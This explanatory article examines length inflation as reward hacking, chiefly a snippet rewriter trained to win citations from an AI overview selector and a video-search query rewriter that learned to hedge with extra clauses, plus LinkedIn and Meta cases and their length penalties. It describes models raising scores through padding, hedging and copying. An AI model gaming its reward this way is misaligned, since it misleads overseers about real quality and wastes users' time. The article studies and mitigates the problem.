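# Length inflation as reward hacking in search-ranking and citation rewards

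## How a search snippet becomes something a model is trained to improve

Length inflation occurs when a language model's output grows longer during training because longer text earns a higher score. Chatbots are the familiar case, since the people who rate their answers tend to mistake long answers for thorough ones. It can also happen in search, when a model rewords web text so that a search engine ranks it higher or an AI-written answer cites it. Such a model can often raise its score by writing more instead of writing better, even when the text is only a sentence or two long.

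### From a query to a cited answer

For each page it finds, a search engine shows an address, a title and a snippet, which is the short extract under the title. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google builds the snippet automatically, mostly from the page's text, choosing what best relates to the search, so one page can have different snippets for different queries. Sometimes Google uses the meta description, a summary that the site owner puts in the page's code. The meta description can be any length, but Google cuts the snippet as needed, typically to fit the width of the device. Site owners can also set a maximum snippet length or block snippets entirely.

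An AI overview is an answer that a language model writes from search results, citing some of them. Google's version appears above the ordinary results and reaches more than 2 billion people, according to a company figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They got an overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

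In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) built the simplest version of such a system for experiments. A search engine takes a query and returns a list of addresses, titles and snippets. A language model, called the selector, reads the list, picks the results that look most relevant and cites them. Smirnov's selector received seven to ten results and could cite three.

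Smirnov ran one of the queries, "starbucks gift cards 10", seven times with small changes, such as shuffling the order of the results or rewording the instructions. The selector cited a Best Buy page and an Amazon page selling packs of $10 cards in all seven runs. It never cited a Walmart page whose snippet also offered Starbucks gift cards. All three pages were relevant to the query, so relevance alone does not explain the choice. If the wording of the snippet affected the choice, rewording it might change the result.

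Commercial products use more than the snippet. Google tells site owners that its AI features send out several related queries at once and then review information from the pages they retrieve. Some systems also search repeatedly and read long stretches of each page, though Smirnov notes that these are slower and cost more. Findings about snippets therefore apply most directly to systems that decide from the results list alone.

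The text should also be short because a language model can read only a limited amount at once, and long inputs are expensive to process. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for the business of getting cited by AI search. Its test system received only the top five Google results for each query, because of the model's input limit and because the computation required grows with the square of the input's length. A snippet that doubles in size leaves less room for its competitors and raises the cost of every query in which it appears.

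### Why site owners want the citation

Publishers have long relied on visits from search engines for advertising income and subscribers, and AI overviews reduce those visits. The best evidence is a randomized experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), in which 1,065 American participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed the overviews from Google's results. On queries that triggered an overview, participants who could see it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those who could not, a fall of about 38%. A July 2026 abstract by Agarwal reports a fall of 39.8%.

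A citation in the overview can win back some of that traffic, but not much. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. About 1% of visits to a page with an overview led to a click on a source cited in it. The study counted only the first three cited sources, the most that Google then highlighted on desktop before the user asked for more.

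Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, argue that these rare clicks are worth competing for. They cite an industry analysis in which visitors from AI search became customers 23 times as often as visitors from ordinary search. But in the experiment on Google users, which Agarwal and Sen report in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, people who clicked through after seeing an overview spent about as long on the site as other visitors and left about as quickly. The experiment did not measure purchases, so the two findings can both be true. Whether or not these visitors buy more, Tian and colleagues also make the simpler argument that a page gets no visits from an overview that doesn't cite it. In their tests, 43% of pages on the right topic were not cited.

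### Training a rewriter

A site owner could try out wordings by hand, and reinforcement learning automates that trial and error. The model being trained, called the rewriter, produces a new version of a snippet. The training program replaces the old snippet with the new one in the list of results, runs the selector and turns the outcome into a number, the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the selector cites the rewritten result and 0 if it does not. The program then adjusts the rewriter to make high-scoring versions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this cycle many times, without anyone telling the rewriter what a good snippet looks like.

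Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for making that adjustment, and Smirnov used a variant of it. The rewriter produces several versions of the same snippet, eight in Smirnov's case, and the program compares them with one another. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training models to reason, gives the formula for the "advantage" of each version, meaning how strongly training should push towards it or away from it:

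advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the selector cites two of the eight versions. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each cited version has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six has about −0.58. Training makes every word choice in the two cited versions somewhat more likely and every word choice in the other six somewhat less likely.

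If the selector cites all eight versions, every reward is 1, the average is 1, and no version is better than the average. The same happens at zero if it cites none of them. In both cases the rewriter learns nothing from the group, because the program has no difference in reward to compare. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often to expect this. If each version has a probability p of earning the reward, a group of eight is unanimous, meaning all its rewards are the same, with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% for a snippet with an even chance of citation and about 66% for one with a 5% chance, so most of the computing on the second snippet is wasted. On a large collection of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. There is no reason to expect the same figure for snippets,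 but the formula holds for any yes-or-no reward.

When only some versions in a group are cited, the program can't identify which of their features earned the citation. Suppose the two cited versions have 60 words each and the other six have 30. The longer ones may have won because they gave a price, or because the selector favours longer entries. Either way, the same update makes long snippets more likely, along with everything else the winners had in common. If the cited versions tend to be longer across many groups, the rewriter's output gets longer.

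The training formula can also make outputs longer, whatever the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that standard GRPO divides each output's influence by its length. A long failed output is therefore penalized less per word than a short one, so failed outputs tend to get longer during training. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In the example above, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, and a unanimous group still provides no training signal. Smirnov trained with Dr. GRPO, so this bias is unlikely to explain the growth in the snippet experiment.

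### Reward hacking

A reward stands in for something harder to measure. A citation is supposed to indicate that a result is useful to the person searching. Reward hacking means raising the score without serving the purpose it stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, also gives a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to get worse as the score goes up. A padded snippet that wins a citation meets the looser definition. Whether it meets the stricter one depends on what counts as a loss. The obvious candidates are the reader's time, the cost of processing the extra text, and the citation another result would otherwise have had, because a selector that cites exactly three results has to drop one to make room.

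The survey describes style, and length in particular, as the most common target of reward hacking in language models. In its account, which concerns rewards learned from human preferences, raters find complicated answers hard to judge and treat length as a sign of thoroughness, and the scoring model learns the same preference. The model being trained then pads its text with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. This bias in human raters doesn't prove that a selector that picks search results also favors length.

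### Rewards and lengths that are easy to confuse

A ranking reward increases when a rewriter moves text up the list of search results. A citation reward, in the sense used so far, increases when the selector cites the text. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Google's overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query. In a survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can even make a search engine less likely to retrieve it.

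The model that writes the answer needs a different skill, which is citing other people's pages well. Aggarwal and colleagues describe two measures of it. Citation recall is high when relevant citations support all the statements in an answer, and citation precision is high when each citation supports the statement it is attached to. Martinez quotes a 2023 audit of four AI search products, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In 2026, Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 separate claims in Google's overviews and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, mostly because the text the researchers could retrieve did not mention the point. A training reward can target this skill too. Researchers may also call that a citation reward, although it rewards citing rather than getting cited.

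"Length" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of words in the source text, which grows when a rewriter pads a snippet, or the share of the answer credited to a source. Aggarwal and colleagues measure that share with a score called Word Count, which is the number of words in sentences that cite the source divided by the number of words in the whole answer. If a sentence cites several sources, they share its words equally. If an answer has 100 words and 40 of them are in sentences that cite only one page, that page scores 40%. Because the score doesn't count the words on the page itself, a short page can score high and a long one can score zero.

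The distinction affects how to read the field's best-known figure, Aggarwal and colleagues' claim that their methods raise visibility by up to 40%. Martinez traces it mainly to one method, adding quotations, which raised a source's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2% on a version of the score that gives more weight to early sentences. The source was already among the five given to the model, so the figure describes credit within an answer, not whether a search engine would have found the page or a reader would have clicked on it. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a rewriter trained with GRPO on visibility scores of this kind, so its reward can take a range of values, whereas Smirnov's was yes or no.

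The number of citations in an answer can increase while every source in it stays the same length. Smirnov fixed the number at three, but it varies in commercial products. Martinez cites a study in which ChatGPT cited fewer sources than Google or Perplexity but relied more heavily on each.

### When length is a shortcut

Added length is a hack when it raises the score without giving the reader anything useful, but not when it carries facts the reader needs, even if the score rises just as much. In its advice on meta descriptions, Google calls "Mechanical pencil" too short and prefers a description several times as long, which says the pencil sharpens itself, comes with refills and is available in two colors. Those extra words tell a shopper something about the pencil. Using the same number of words to call it perfect and amazing would be a hack if it raised the score. So would inventing a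 feature, since a false claim is of no use to a reader however informative it looks.

Many uncited pages lack information that the query calls for. Tian and colleagues compared 949 pairs of pages that an AI search system had retrieved for the same query, citing only one page in each pair. A language model diagnosed why the other page went uncited, and human annotators agreed with its diagnosis in 84% of a sample of 100. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page did not contain information that answered the query, or had it for the wrong place or time. In only 5.4%, the problem was how the page presented the information, a category that covers both pages that say too little and pages that ramble. When a page lacks the needed information, the honest repair is to add it, which will usually make the text longer.

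A rising word count during training is not enough to show reward hacking. The cleanest check is to compare two versions of a text that contain the same useful facts at different lengths. If the scorer gives the longer one a higher score, it has a length bias that a rewriter trained against it can exploit. Not all padding works. In Smirnov's gift-card example, the longest of the six snippets shown came from Starbucks's own site and consisted mostly of the phrase "Carousel content with 3 slides" and near-copies of it. The selector cited that page in two of seven runs.

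## The experiment in which a snippet rewriter learned to write longer

Smirnov published the snippet experiment in March 2026 as its only author. It tested whether a small language model could learn to reword snippets so that an AI overview would cite them. Length inflation was a side result that appeared when Smirnov removed the length term from the reward.

### The queries, the selector and the rewriter

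The queries come from a dataset that Amazon released in 2022. *Shopping Queries Image Dataset (SQID)* (2024) describes it as a large collection of queries from real Amazon users, with up to 40 products for each query and a judgment of each product's relevance. Smirnov used about 3,000 of the queries but replaced the products with web pages. For each query, Smirnov collected ten results from a real search engine, discarded those whose snippets ended in an ellipsis, and kept the query if at least seven results remained. Amazon's relevance judgments do not cover these pages, so the experiment had no independent measure of which results deserved a citation.

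In most runs the selector was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. It was instructed to return only the identifiers of the three most relevant results, so it did not write an answer. Smirnov reports that preliminary tests with more realistic prompts gave strongly correlated results, but provides no figures.

A selector that never opens a page is a simplification, but some current systems come close to it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave search-assisted models the same search results and measured how often they answered without opening any page. The share ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across models. When Luna, an OpenAI model, used its own search tool, it answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases.

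The rewriter was Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters. The selector saw the title, address and snippet, but the rewriter could change only the snippet. Its instructions were to make the target phrase better and, in the version that eventually worked, to "take the best" from the competing snippets. They did not mention citations.

Smirnov sampled the rewrites at a temperature of 3.0. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and at 1.0 a model samples from its unmodified probabilities. At 3.0, a word that would be 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only 10 times less likely. The eight versions of each snippet therefore differ widely, which makes unanimous groups less likely.

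### A first attempt that failed

In the first version of the experiment, the rewriter saw only the snippet it had to improve and none of the competing results. Smirnov tried models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate randomly generated rewrites as a warm-up, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that limited length, but the attempt failed.

This was surprising because a similar setup had worked in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. That rewriter was also small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and also had no access to competing pages. On a set of research questions, it raised the share of the answer credited to the rewritten page from 20.1% to 37.5%. Smirnov attributes the different outcome to the length limit and to snippets being shorter than whole documents.

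The two experiments also differed in how much guidance the rewriter had. In the successful one, the warm-up examples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that had a list of rules about what the answering model favors. The reward then included a score for following those rules. When the researchers removed the reward for visibility and kept the rest, the credited share still reached 34.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rules and examples, and little from trial and error against the answering model. Smirnov's rewriter had no such guidance and had to learn what the selector favored from yes-or-no outcomes.

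Smirnov then added the competing snippets to the rewriter's input, and the reward began to rise. Smirnov's explanation is that the selector compares the snippets on a list with one another, so it is hard to write a winning one without seeing the others.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Smirnov also dropped the warm-up and added a system instruction at the stage that introduced the rival snippets. Seeing those snippets also gives the rewriter material to copy, and Smirnov's sample rewrites do contain phrases from them. The rewriter may have won by borrowing product details that its own snippet lacked, whether or not they were true of the page.

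### Training without a length term

Smirnov repeated the training with the competing snippets visible and citation as the only reward. Citations rose, and the rewrites grew longer than the competing snippets. Smirnov describes the added length as reward hacking and as evidence that the selector has some length bias.

During this run, the training program still calculated a length score for each rewrite but left it out of the reward. The score follows the length penalty in *DAPO*, which is 0 for outputs up to a set length and then falls steadily to −1 as they get longer. Smirnov's version runs from 1, for a rewrite about as long as the original snippet, down to 0 for one that is much longer. If the two scores differ only by this shift, the calculation is:

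- length score = 1, for lengths up to a target T
- length score = 1 − (length − T) ÷ W, for lengths between T and T + W
- length score = 0, for anything longer

Smirnov does not give the values of T and W. If both were 30 words, a 45-word rewrite would score 0.5, while rewrites of 60 and 200 words would both score 0. A fall in the score shows that rewrites grew longer than the original snippets, but not by how many words. Once the score reaches 0, further growth does not change it.

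Because the score was not part of the reward, the rewriter had no direct incentive to write more or less. Its snippets still grew, which suggests that the longer versions in each group tended to win the citations. The training formula probably did not cause the growth, since Smirnov used Dr. GRPO.

Random drift is harder to exclude. Many training programs add a penalty, the KL term, to keep a model close to its original behavior. Smirnov left it out, as *DAPO* does, so nothing pulled the rewrites back towards their original length. There is no particular reason to expect drift to produce longer text or to coincide with a rise in citations. Still, Smirnov describes only one length-free run, and repeating it with different random seeds would show whether the growth is reliable.

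The instructions encouraged the rewriter to collect the best parts of competing snippets, and a longer snippet has room for more of them. The selector may have preferred the length, the additional product details, or both. Smirnov prints none of the rewrites from this run, so readers can't check how much of the added text was padding.

### Whether the selector was biased

Smirnov argues that selectors have biases, based on a test run before the training. For each of 90 queries, Smirnov ran the selector once normally and once with each of six changes: a higher temperature, a shuffled list, shuffled addresses, a slightly different prompt, a very different prompt and another model. If the selector kept citing the same snippet despite the changes, Smirnov counted that as a sign of bias.

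Some repetition would occur by chance. To estimate how much, Smirnov considered a selector that picks three results at random. On a list of N results, each result has a probability p = 3/N of a citation in any one run. Over seven independent runs, the probability of exactly k citations follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ

C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of seven. On a list of seven results, p is 3/7, and a given snippet has a 2.0% chance of no citations and a 0.3% chance of seven. On a list of ten, the chances are 8.2% and 0.02%. Smirnov puts both chances at about 2%, which is correct for no citations on a list of seven but too high for seven citations on a list of any length in the test.

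In 48 of the 90 queries, the selector cited at least one particular snippet in all seven runs. In 30, there were two or more snippets that it never cited. Each query has several snippets that could be cited in every run or in none, so the table shows how often a random selector would produce the same patterns per query.

| Pattern across seven runs | Random selector, 7 results | Random selector, 10 results | Smirnov's 90 queries |
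|---|---|---|---|
| At least one snippet with seven citations | 1.9% | 0.2% | 53% |
| Two or more snippets with no citations | 0.3% | 18% | 33% |

The first row rules out random selection. The second row is weaker evidence against it, because a random selector would often leave out two results on a list of ten.

A fair selector that always found the three most useful results would also cite the same ones in every run, so ruling out random selection does not establish bias. Smirnov replies that most results for simple product searches are relevant, and gives the query "starbucks gift cards 10" as an example. But relevant results can still differ in how well they match a query. The Best Buy and Amazon pages that were selected every time both mention $10 gift cards in their titles. The Walmart page that was never selected is a general gift-card listing whose snippet mentions a $40 pack, so a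 person looking for $10 cards might well make the same choice.

A fair test has to compare results that are equally useful. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a search agent based on GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents it first saw at the top of a list and 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth place. Much of this 42.3-point gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the positions of paired documents that supported the same fact, moving up raised a document's chance of citation by only 7.9 points, and not at all in a follow-up test. The two comparisons used different sets of documents, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of quality. Differences in quality could also explain much of the persistence in Smirnov's test.

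Some biases do persist under this kind of control. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models on pairs of items that met the same requirements. They kept each item's title and content fixed and swapped the apparent source websites. In shopping searches, an item's chance of selection was between 19.2 and 64.7 percentage points higher when it carried the name of a site the model preferred. This supports Smirnov's general claim that selectors respond to more than relevance, but it concerns a result's source rather than its length.

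### The test on new queries

Smirnov tested the trained rewriter on 90 queries it had not seen in training. For each query, Smirnov chose one snippet, had the rewriter reword it, and checked whether the selector cited that result before and after the change. Smirnov repeated the check with changes like those in the bias test. The selector was GPT-4.1-nano, as in training, in all but one version of the test, which used GPT-5-nano. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a rewriter trained against one selector can also win citations from others.

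Smirnov concludes that the training succeeded, but gives the citation rates only in a chart. The sample has 90 queries, so a citation rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, although comparing the same queries before and after rewriting helps reduce the uncertainty. Models' choices also vary from run to run. When Selvam and Ghosh reran GPT-5.4 on identical inputs, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed. That percentage may be different for Smirnov's selectors, but a difference of a few queries could be noise.

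The rewriter in this test appears to be the one from Smirnov's best run, which had a length term in its reward. If so, the test supports the claim that rewording a snippet can win citations, but it does not measure length inflation. The evidence for length inflation comes from the training log of the run without that term, and Smirnov reports no test of that run's rewriter on new queries.

### Why training failed against one selector

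Smirnov also trained rewriters against other selectors. The reward rose with GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano, but stayed flat with GPT-5-mini.

To find out why, Smirnov shuffled one part of the search results at a time, again on 90 queries. In one version, Smirnov moved the addresses to different results and left the titles and snippets in place. If a model relies on addresses, this should change which snippets it selects. Shuffling the snippets caused the largest changes for every model except GPT-5-mini, for which shuffling the addresses mattered more. A rewriter that can change only the snippet would have little influence on a selector that decides mainly by address.

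Moving the addresses in the shuffle test creates mismatched results, such as a Walmart title with an Amazon address, and GPT-5-mini may have reacted to the mismatch instead of preferring certain sites. Song and colleagues avoided much of this problem by also replacing the site names in the text. In a separate test, they hid all information about the source and then restored it in stages. In nine of 11 models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in source preference. They did not test GPT-5-mini, but the result makes it more plausible that a selector could decide largely by address.

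However, relying on the source is a matter of degree and does not by itself make training fail. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source names. The models included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, both of which Smirnov's rewriters could influence. GPT-4.1-mini was among the models with the stronger source preferences. GPT-4.1-nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown the organization's name, but only 53% of the time when shown its X handle.

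GPT-5-mini does respond to the text it reads. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and five other models pairs of product reviews with invented brand and publisher names. When only one review mentioned a price, the odds that GPT-5-mini would cite that review first were about 6 to 1. The model may respond to content mainly when familiar names are absent, or when it has a whole review to read. Smirnov also suggests that the training could be at fault, because a 1-billion-parameter rewriter may not have produced enough varied attempts to find one that worked.

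Researchers can repeat these runs with the same selectors only until December 11, 2026, when OpenAI will withdraw the August 2025 versions of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from its API, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-5-nano. Song and colleagues included Luna in their shopping test, where an item that carried a preferred site's name was 27.0 points more likely to be selected. Smirnov's length-free training has no follow-up on a newer model.

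### Separating length from information

The most important missing experiment would compare rewrites of equal length, with and without new facts. It could test a 30-word snippet against two 60-word versions, one that adds facts from the page, such as the price and pack size, and one that adds only general praise. If the praise-only version gained citations, that would point to length bias. If only the version with new facts gained them, the selector would be rewarding information, and some of the added length in Smirnov's rewrites might be useful to readers.

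Vishwakarma and colleagues ran part of this comparison. The two reviews in each pair differed in length by no more than 5%, so extra words can't explain the advantage of mentioning a price, which appeared in all six models. Adding information can therefore lead to a citation without adding length. The study did not vary length on its own, so whether padding alone can do the same remains unknown from this work.

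## The same shortcut in a working video search engine

Smirnov's evidence of length inflation comes from a single training log. Engineers at a major short-video platform found the same problem in a search engine with real users, and their figures are more complete. Their system, CoRe (Context Relevance), rewrites queries instead of snippets. It trains on a ranking reward computed with the search engine's own relevance model. During a pilot deployment, the rewrites grew longer while the reward kept rising. The engineers identified two reasons, added a length penalty and measured its effect.

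Search engines rewrite queries because people often type too little to make their meaning clear. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting in Video Search*, give the example of "Guang Liang", which could mean a singer or a brand of liquor. Their rewriter, which runs in WeChat, uses a person's history to work out which. The search engine still uses the original query, but it also uses the rewrite to find additional videos and adjust their ranking. CoRe does a similar job with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that reads the query and the latest document from the user's session.

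Users don't see the rewritten query, so extra length doesn't take up their time. It can still make the query less effective, because a query that lists several possible meanings no longer specifies which one the user meant.

### How CoRe scores a rewrite

The relevance model takes a rewrite and a video and returns a score for how well they match. About a third of the score comes from text alone and the rest from a multimodal model. To score one rewrite, the training program compares it with three groups of videos:

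- S_pos is its average relevance to videos that people clicked, with more weight on those with a high click-through rate.
- S_neg is its average relevance to videos that people saw and skipped, with more weight on those that people usually ignore.
- S_rand is its average relevance to five random videos.

The program then combines the averages:

base reward = (S_pos ÷ S_neg) × (S_pos ÷ S_rand)^0.05

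The production version also gives S_pos a little extra weight and keeps the result between 0.05 and 20.

Most of the reward depends on the first ratio. Clicked and skipped videos come from the same session, so both are usually related to the query, and a good rewrite has to match the clicked ones better. Random videos are much easier to tell apart from clicked ones, and the exponent of 0.05 keeps this easier comparison from dominating the reward. If a rewrite is ten times as relevant to clicked videos as to random ones, the second part of the formula raises the reward by only 12%.

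CoRe's rewriter produces 30 versions of each query. The program pairs the two highest-scoring versions with the two lowest-scoring ones, leaving out pairs whose rewards are too close. Training then makes the better version in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. If the top two versions are usually longer than the bottom two, the rewriter will learn to produce longer versions. The length bias in the standard GRPO formula can't explain CoRe's longer rewrites, because CoRe doesn't use GRPO.

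### Why longer rewrites scored higher

The rewriter had learned to hedge by adding clauses naming several possible meanings of the query. The relevance model scores text slightly higher when it shares words with a video, and the clicked videos in a session usually cover more meanings than the skipped ones. An extra clause was therefore more likely to match a clicked video than a skipped one. It raised S_pos slightly and left S_neg almost unchanged, so the reward went up.

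The length cap removed a penalty for running long that might have limited this growth. CoRe stops every rewrite at 30 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The search engine can use only those 30 tokens, so the reward program scored the same shortened text. Rewrites with the same first 30 tokens got the same reward whether they ended properly at the thirtieth token or the cap cut them off mid-phrase, so the rewriter had no incentive to finish within the limit.

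An invented example shows both effects. Suppose someone searches for "mustang", clicks a video about restoring the car and another about racing it, and skips two advertisements from car dealers. The rewriter could suggest "ford mustang restoration". That query scores 0.60 on the restoration video and 0.20 on the racing video, for an average of 0.40. It scores 0.30 on the skipped videos and 0.04 on the random ones, so the base reward is about 1.50.

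Now suppose the rewriter adds "or mustang drag race, mustang engine sound, mustang review", which brings the rewrite to 20 tokens. Its score on the restoration video falls to 0.58, but its score on the racing video rises to 0.24, so the average is now 0.41. If the other scores stay the same, the reward is about 1.54. A third version keeps listing possibilities until it is cut off at the 30-token cap. Even if its last ten tokens match nothing, it also earns about 1.54. Both long versions earn more than the short one, and the truncated version earns as much as the complete 20-token version.

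The longer query in this example is partly useful, because the user did click the racing video. But the rewriter earned the extra reward by making more guesses, without getting better at choosing between them.

The engineers arrived at this explanation by inspecting the system. They report no test that scored the same queries with and without the added clauses.

### How the engineers noticed

The reward measures were all improving, so the problem was not visible in them. It showed up in two measurements outside the reward. The average length of the rewrites rose slowly from week to week, and the share of rewrites that hit the cap rose sharply.

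The engineers built these measurements into an automatic gate. Every week, they retrain the rewriter on new search logs and test the resulting candidate against the deployed version on logs from the following week. The gate promotes a candidate only if it passes seven checks.

| Measure | What it tracks | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | The score used in training | Must improve |
| S_pos | Relevance to clicked videos | Must improve |
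| S_pos ÷ S_rand | Separation of clicked from random videos | Must improve |
| Average length | Wordiness | Must stay within set bounds |
| Cap rate | Share of rewrites that the cap cuts off | Must stay within set bounds |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability over the ten likeliest next tokens | Must stay within set bounds |
| Surprisal | How unlikely the model finds its own wording, on average | Must stay within set bounds |

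Over five months the gate promoted 16 of 20 candidates. It rejected one because the full reward had fallen and three because of the last four measures, which the engineers call stability metrics. The engineers say a gate that checked only the reward measures would have promoted those three. These three may not be cases of length inflation, because any of the four stability metrics could have caused the rejection and the length penalty was already in place. None of the three problems recurred in the following week's candidate.

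Comparing each candidate with the deployed version also protects the gate from changes in the reward. When the platform upgraded its relevance model in March, the gap in reward between the candidate and the deployed version jumped by about 0.07 for a week and then returned to its usual range. But slow growth may be hard to catch. If the bounds apply to the change since the last version, a rewriter could add a fraction of a token every week and pass each time. The pilot began with this kind of gradual growth, so the gate also needs a limit on total length.

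### The repair

The engineers multiplied the base reward by two penalties:

r = r_base × min(L_target ÷ L, 1)^λ × β^cut

L is the length of the rewrite in tokens, L_target is 25, the exponent λ is 0.05, and β is 0.98. The value of cut is 1 if the cap stopped the rewrite and 0 if it didn't. The first penalty applies to any rewrite longer than 25 tokens, and the second applies to any rewrite stopped by the cap.

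Both penalties are small. A 30-token rewrite loses 0.9% of its reward for length and another 2% if the cap stopped it, about 2.9% in total. In the mustang example, this lowers the unfinished version from 1.54 to 1.49, just below the short version's 1.50. The 20-token version is under the target, so it keeps its 1.54 and still scores highest. The penalties therefore discourage only hedges longer than 25 tokens.

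To test the penalties, the engineers trained two candidates on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without, and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites stopped by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos (S_pos) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| S_pos ÷ S_rand | 11.38 | 11.83 |
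| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

Length fell by 17% and the cap rate fell by more than half. Such small penalties may have had a large effect because CoRe builds its training pairs from only the best two and worst two of 30 versions. When scores are close, a penalty of 2% or 3% can change which versions those are.

The rise in the full reward is weak evidence that the rewrites improved, because the full reward includes the penalties. Suppose the engineers scored both candidates with the complete formula, and that every capped rewrite was 30 tokens long and the others were under 25. The penalties would reduce the first candidate's reward by 2.4% on average and the second's by 1.1%. That difference would account for almost all of the 1.3% gain.

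Relevance to clicked videos is cleaner evidence because it excludes the penalties. It rose by about 5%, which is surprising if hedging had been raising it. Perhaps the longest rewrites covered so many meanings that they obscured the most likely one. But if the base reward stayed about the same, relevance to skipped videos must have risen by a similar proportion. The shorter rewrites may have matched videos better in general without better separating the ones people wanted from the ones they didn't.

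These figures come from one pair of candidates and one week of data, so they don't show how much the result would vary. The platform also ran live tests, in which 10% to 30% of users received each new version. People clicked more and changed their queries less often when search used the rewriter. Those tests compared different uses of the rewriter, so they don't measure the effect of the penalties alone.

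### Similar growth in other products

A LinkedIn project had a similar problem with member summaries. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to condense a member's profile and job searches into a short text. A larger model used the text to predict how the member would respond to job postings, and the first model received a reward when the predictions were accurate. The summaries grew so quickly that the team stopped the run early. The researchers give an explanation similar to the one for CoRe, that a longer summary is more likely to contain something that raises the score.

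The team trained with Dr. GRPO, as Smirnov did, so the reward is a more likely cause than the training formula. Asking the model for two or three sentences slowed the growth, and a length penalty held the summaries at around 150 tokens.

Some of that length was useful. The best summaries raised the accuracy score of LinkedIn's engagement predictor by 3.5% over the baseline, but using only the first two lines of each summary raised it by just 0.5%. A stricter limit would have removed information along with the padding. Meta also had to restrain length. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) added a length penalty because their model, which was rewarded for predicted clicks, tended to write ads that were too long.

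In a second LinkedIn project, described in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn a member's profile into a job-search query of a few words. Another language model graded each query against written criteria. An early version of the criteria did not penalize copying from the profile, and copying lengthened the queries from an average of 14.1 characters before reinforcement learning to 105.9. The grader may have favored the length, the copied details or both, since the two grew together.

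After the team rewrote the criteria to penalize copying, queries averaged between 16.7 and 18.3 characters with all four training algorithms it tried. The new criteria also graded conciseness, so the penalty for copying may not fully explain these lengths. The team then added a fixed rule to one of the GRPO runs, giving the lowest possible reward to any query that copied six consecutive words or a date range from the profile. The average length barely changed, from 17.1 to 17.2 characters, but an independent grader's score rose by 0.147 on a scale from −1 to 1, so normal length did not guarantee that the reward was working properly.

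In the same experiment, the run with the fixed rule improved 2.4 times as much according to the grader used in training as it did according to the independent grader. Part of that gap may come from the graders' somewhat different criteria. CoRe's reward measures all come from the relevance model it trained against, so they could exaggerate its progress in the same way.

Models that write more do not always score higher. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write queries for the medical database PubMed and rewarded it for retrieving publications known to be relevant. One version reasoned about the query before writing it and found 65.1% of these publications. Another version had to write the query immediately and kept expanding its queries. It wrote more than the first but found only 51.9%, though this was still far more than the 10.4% that the original queries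 found. The added terms may have helped at first, but the second version's long outputs also made testing about ten times slower.

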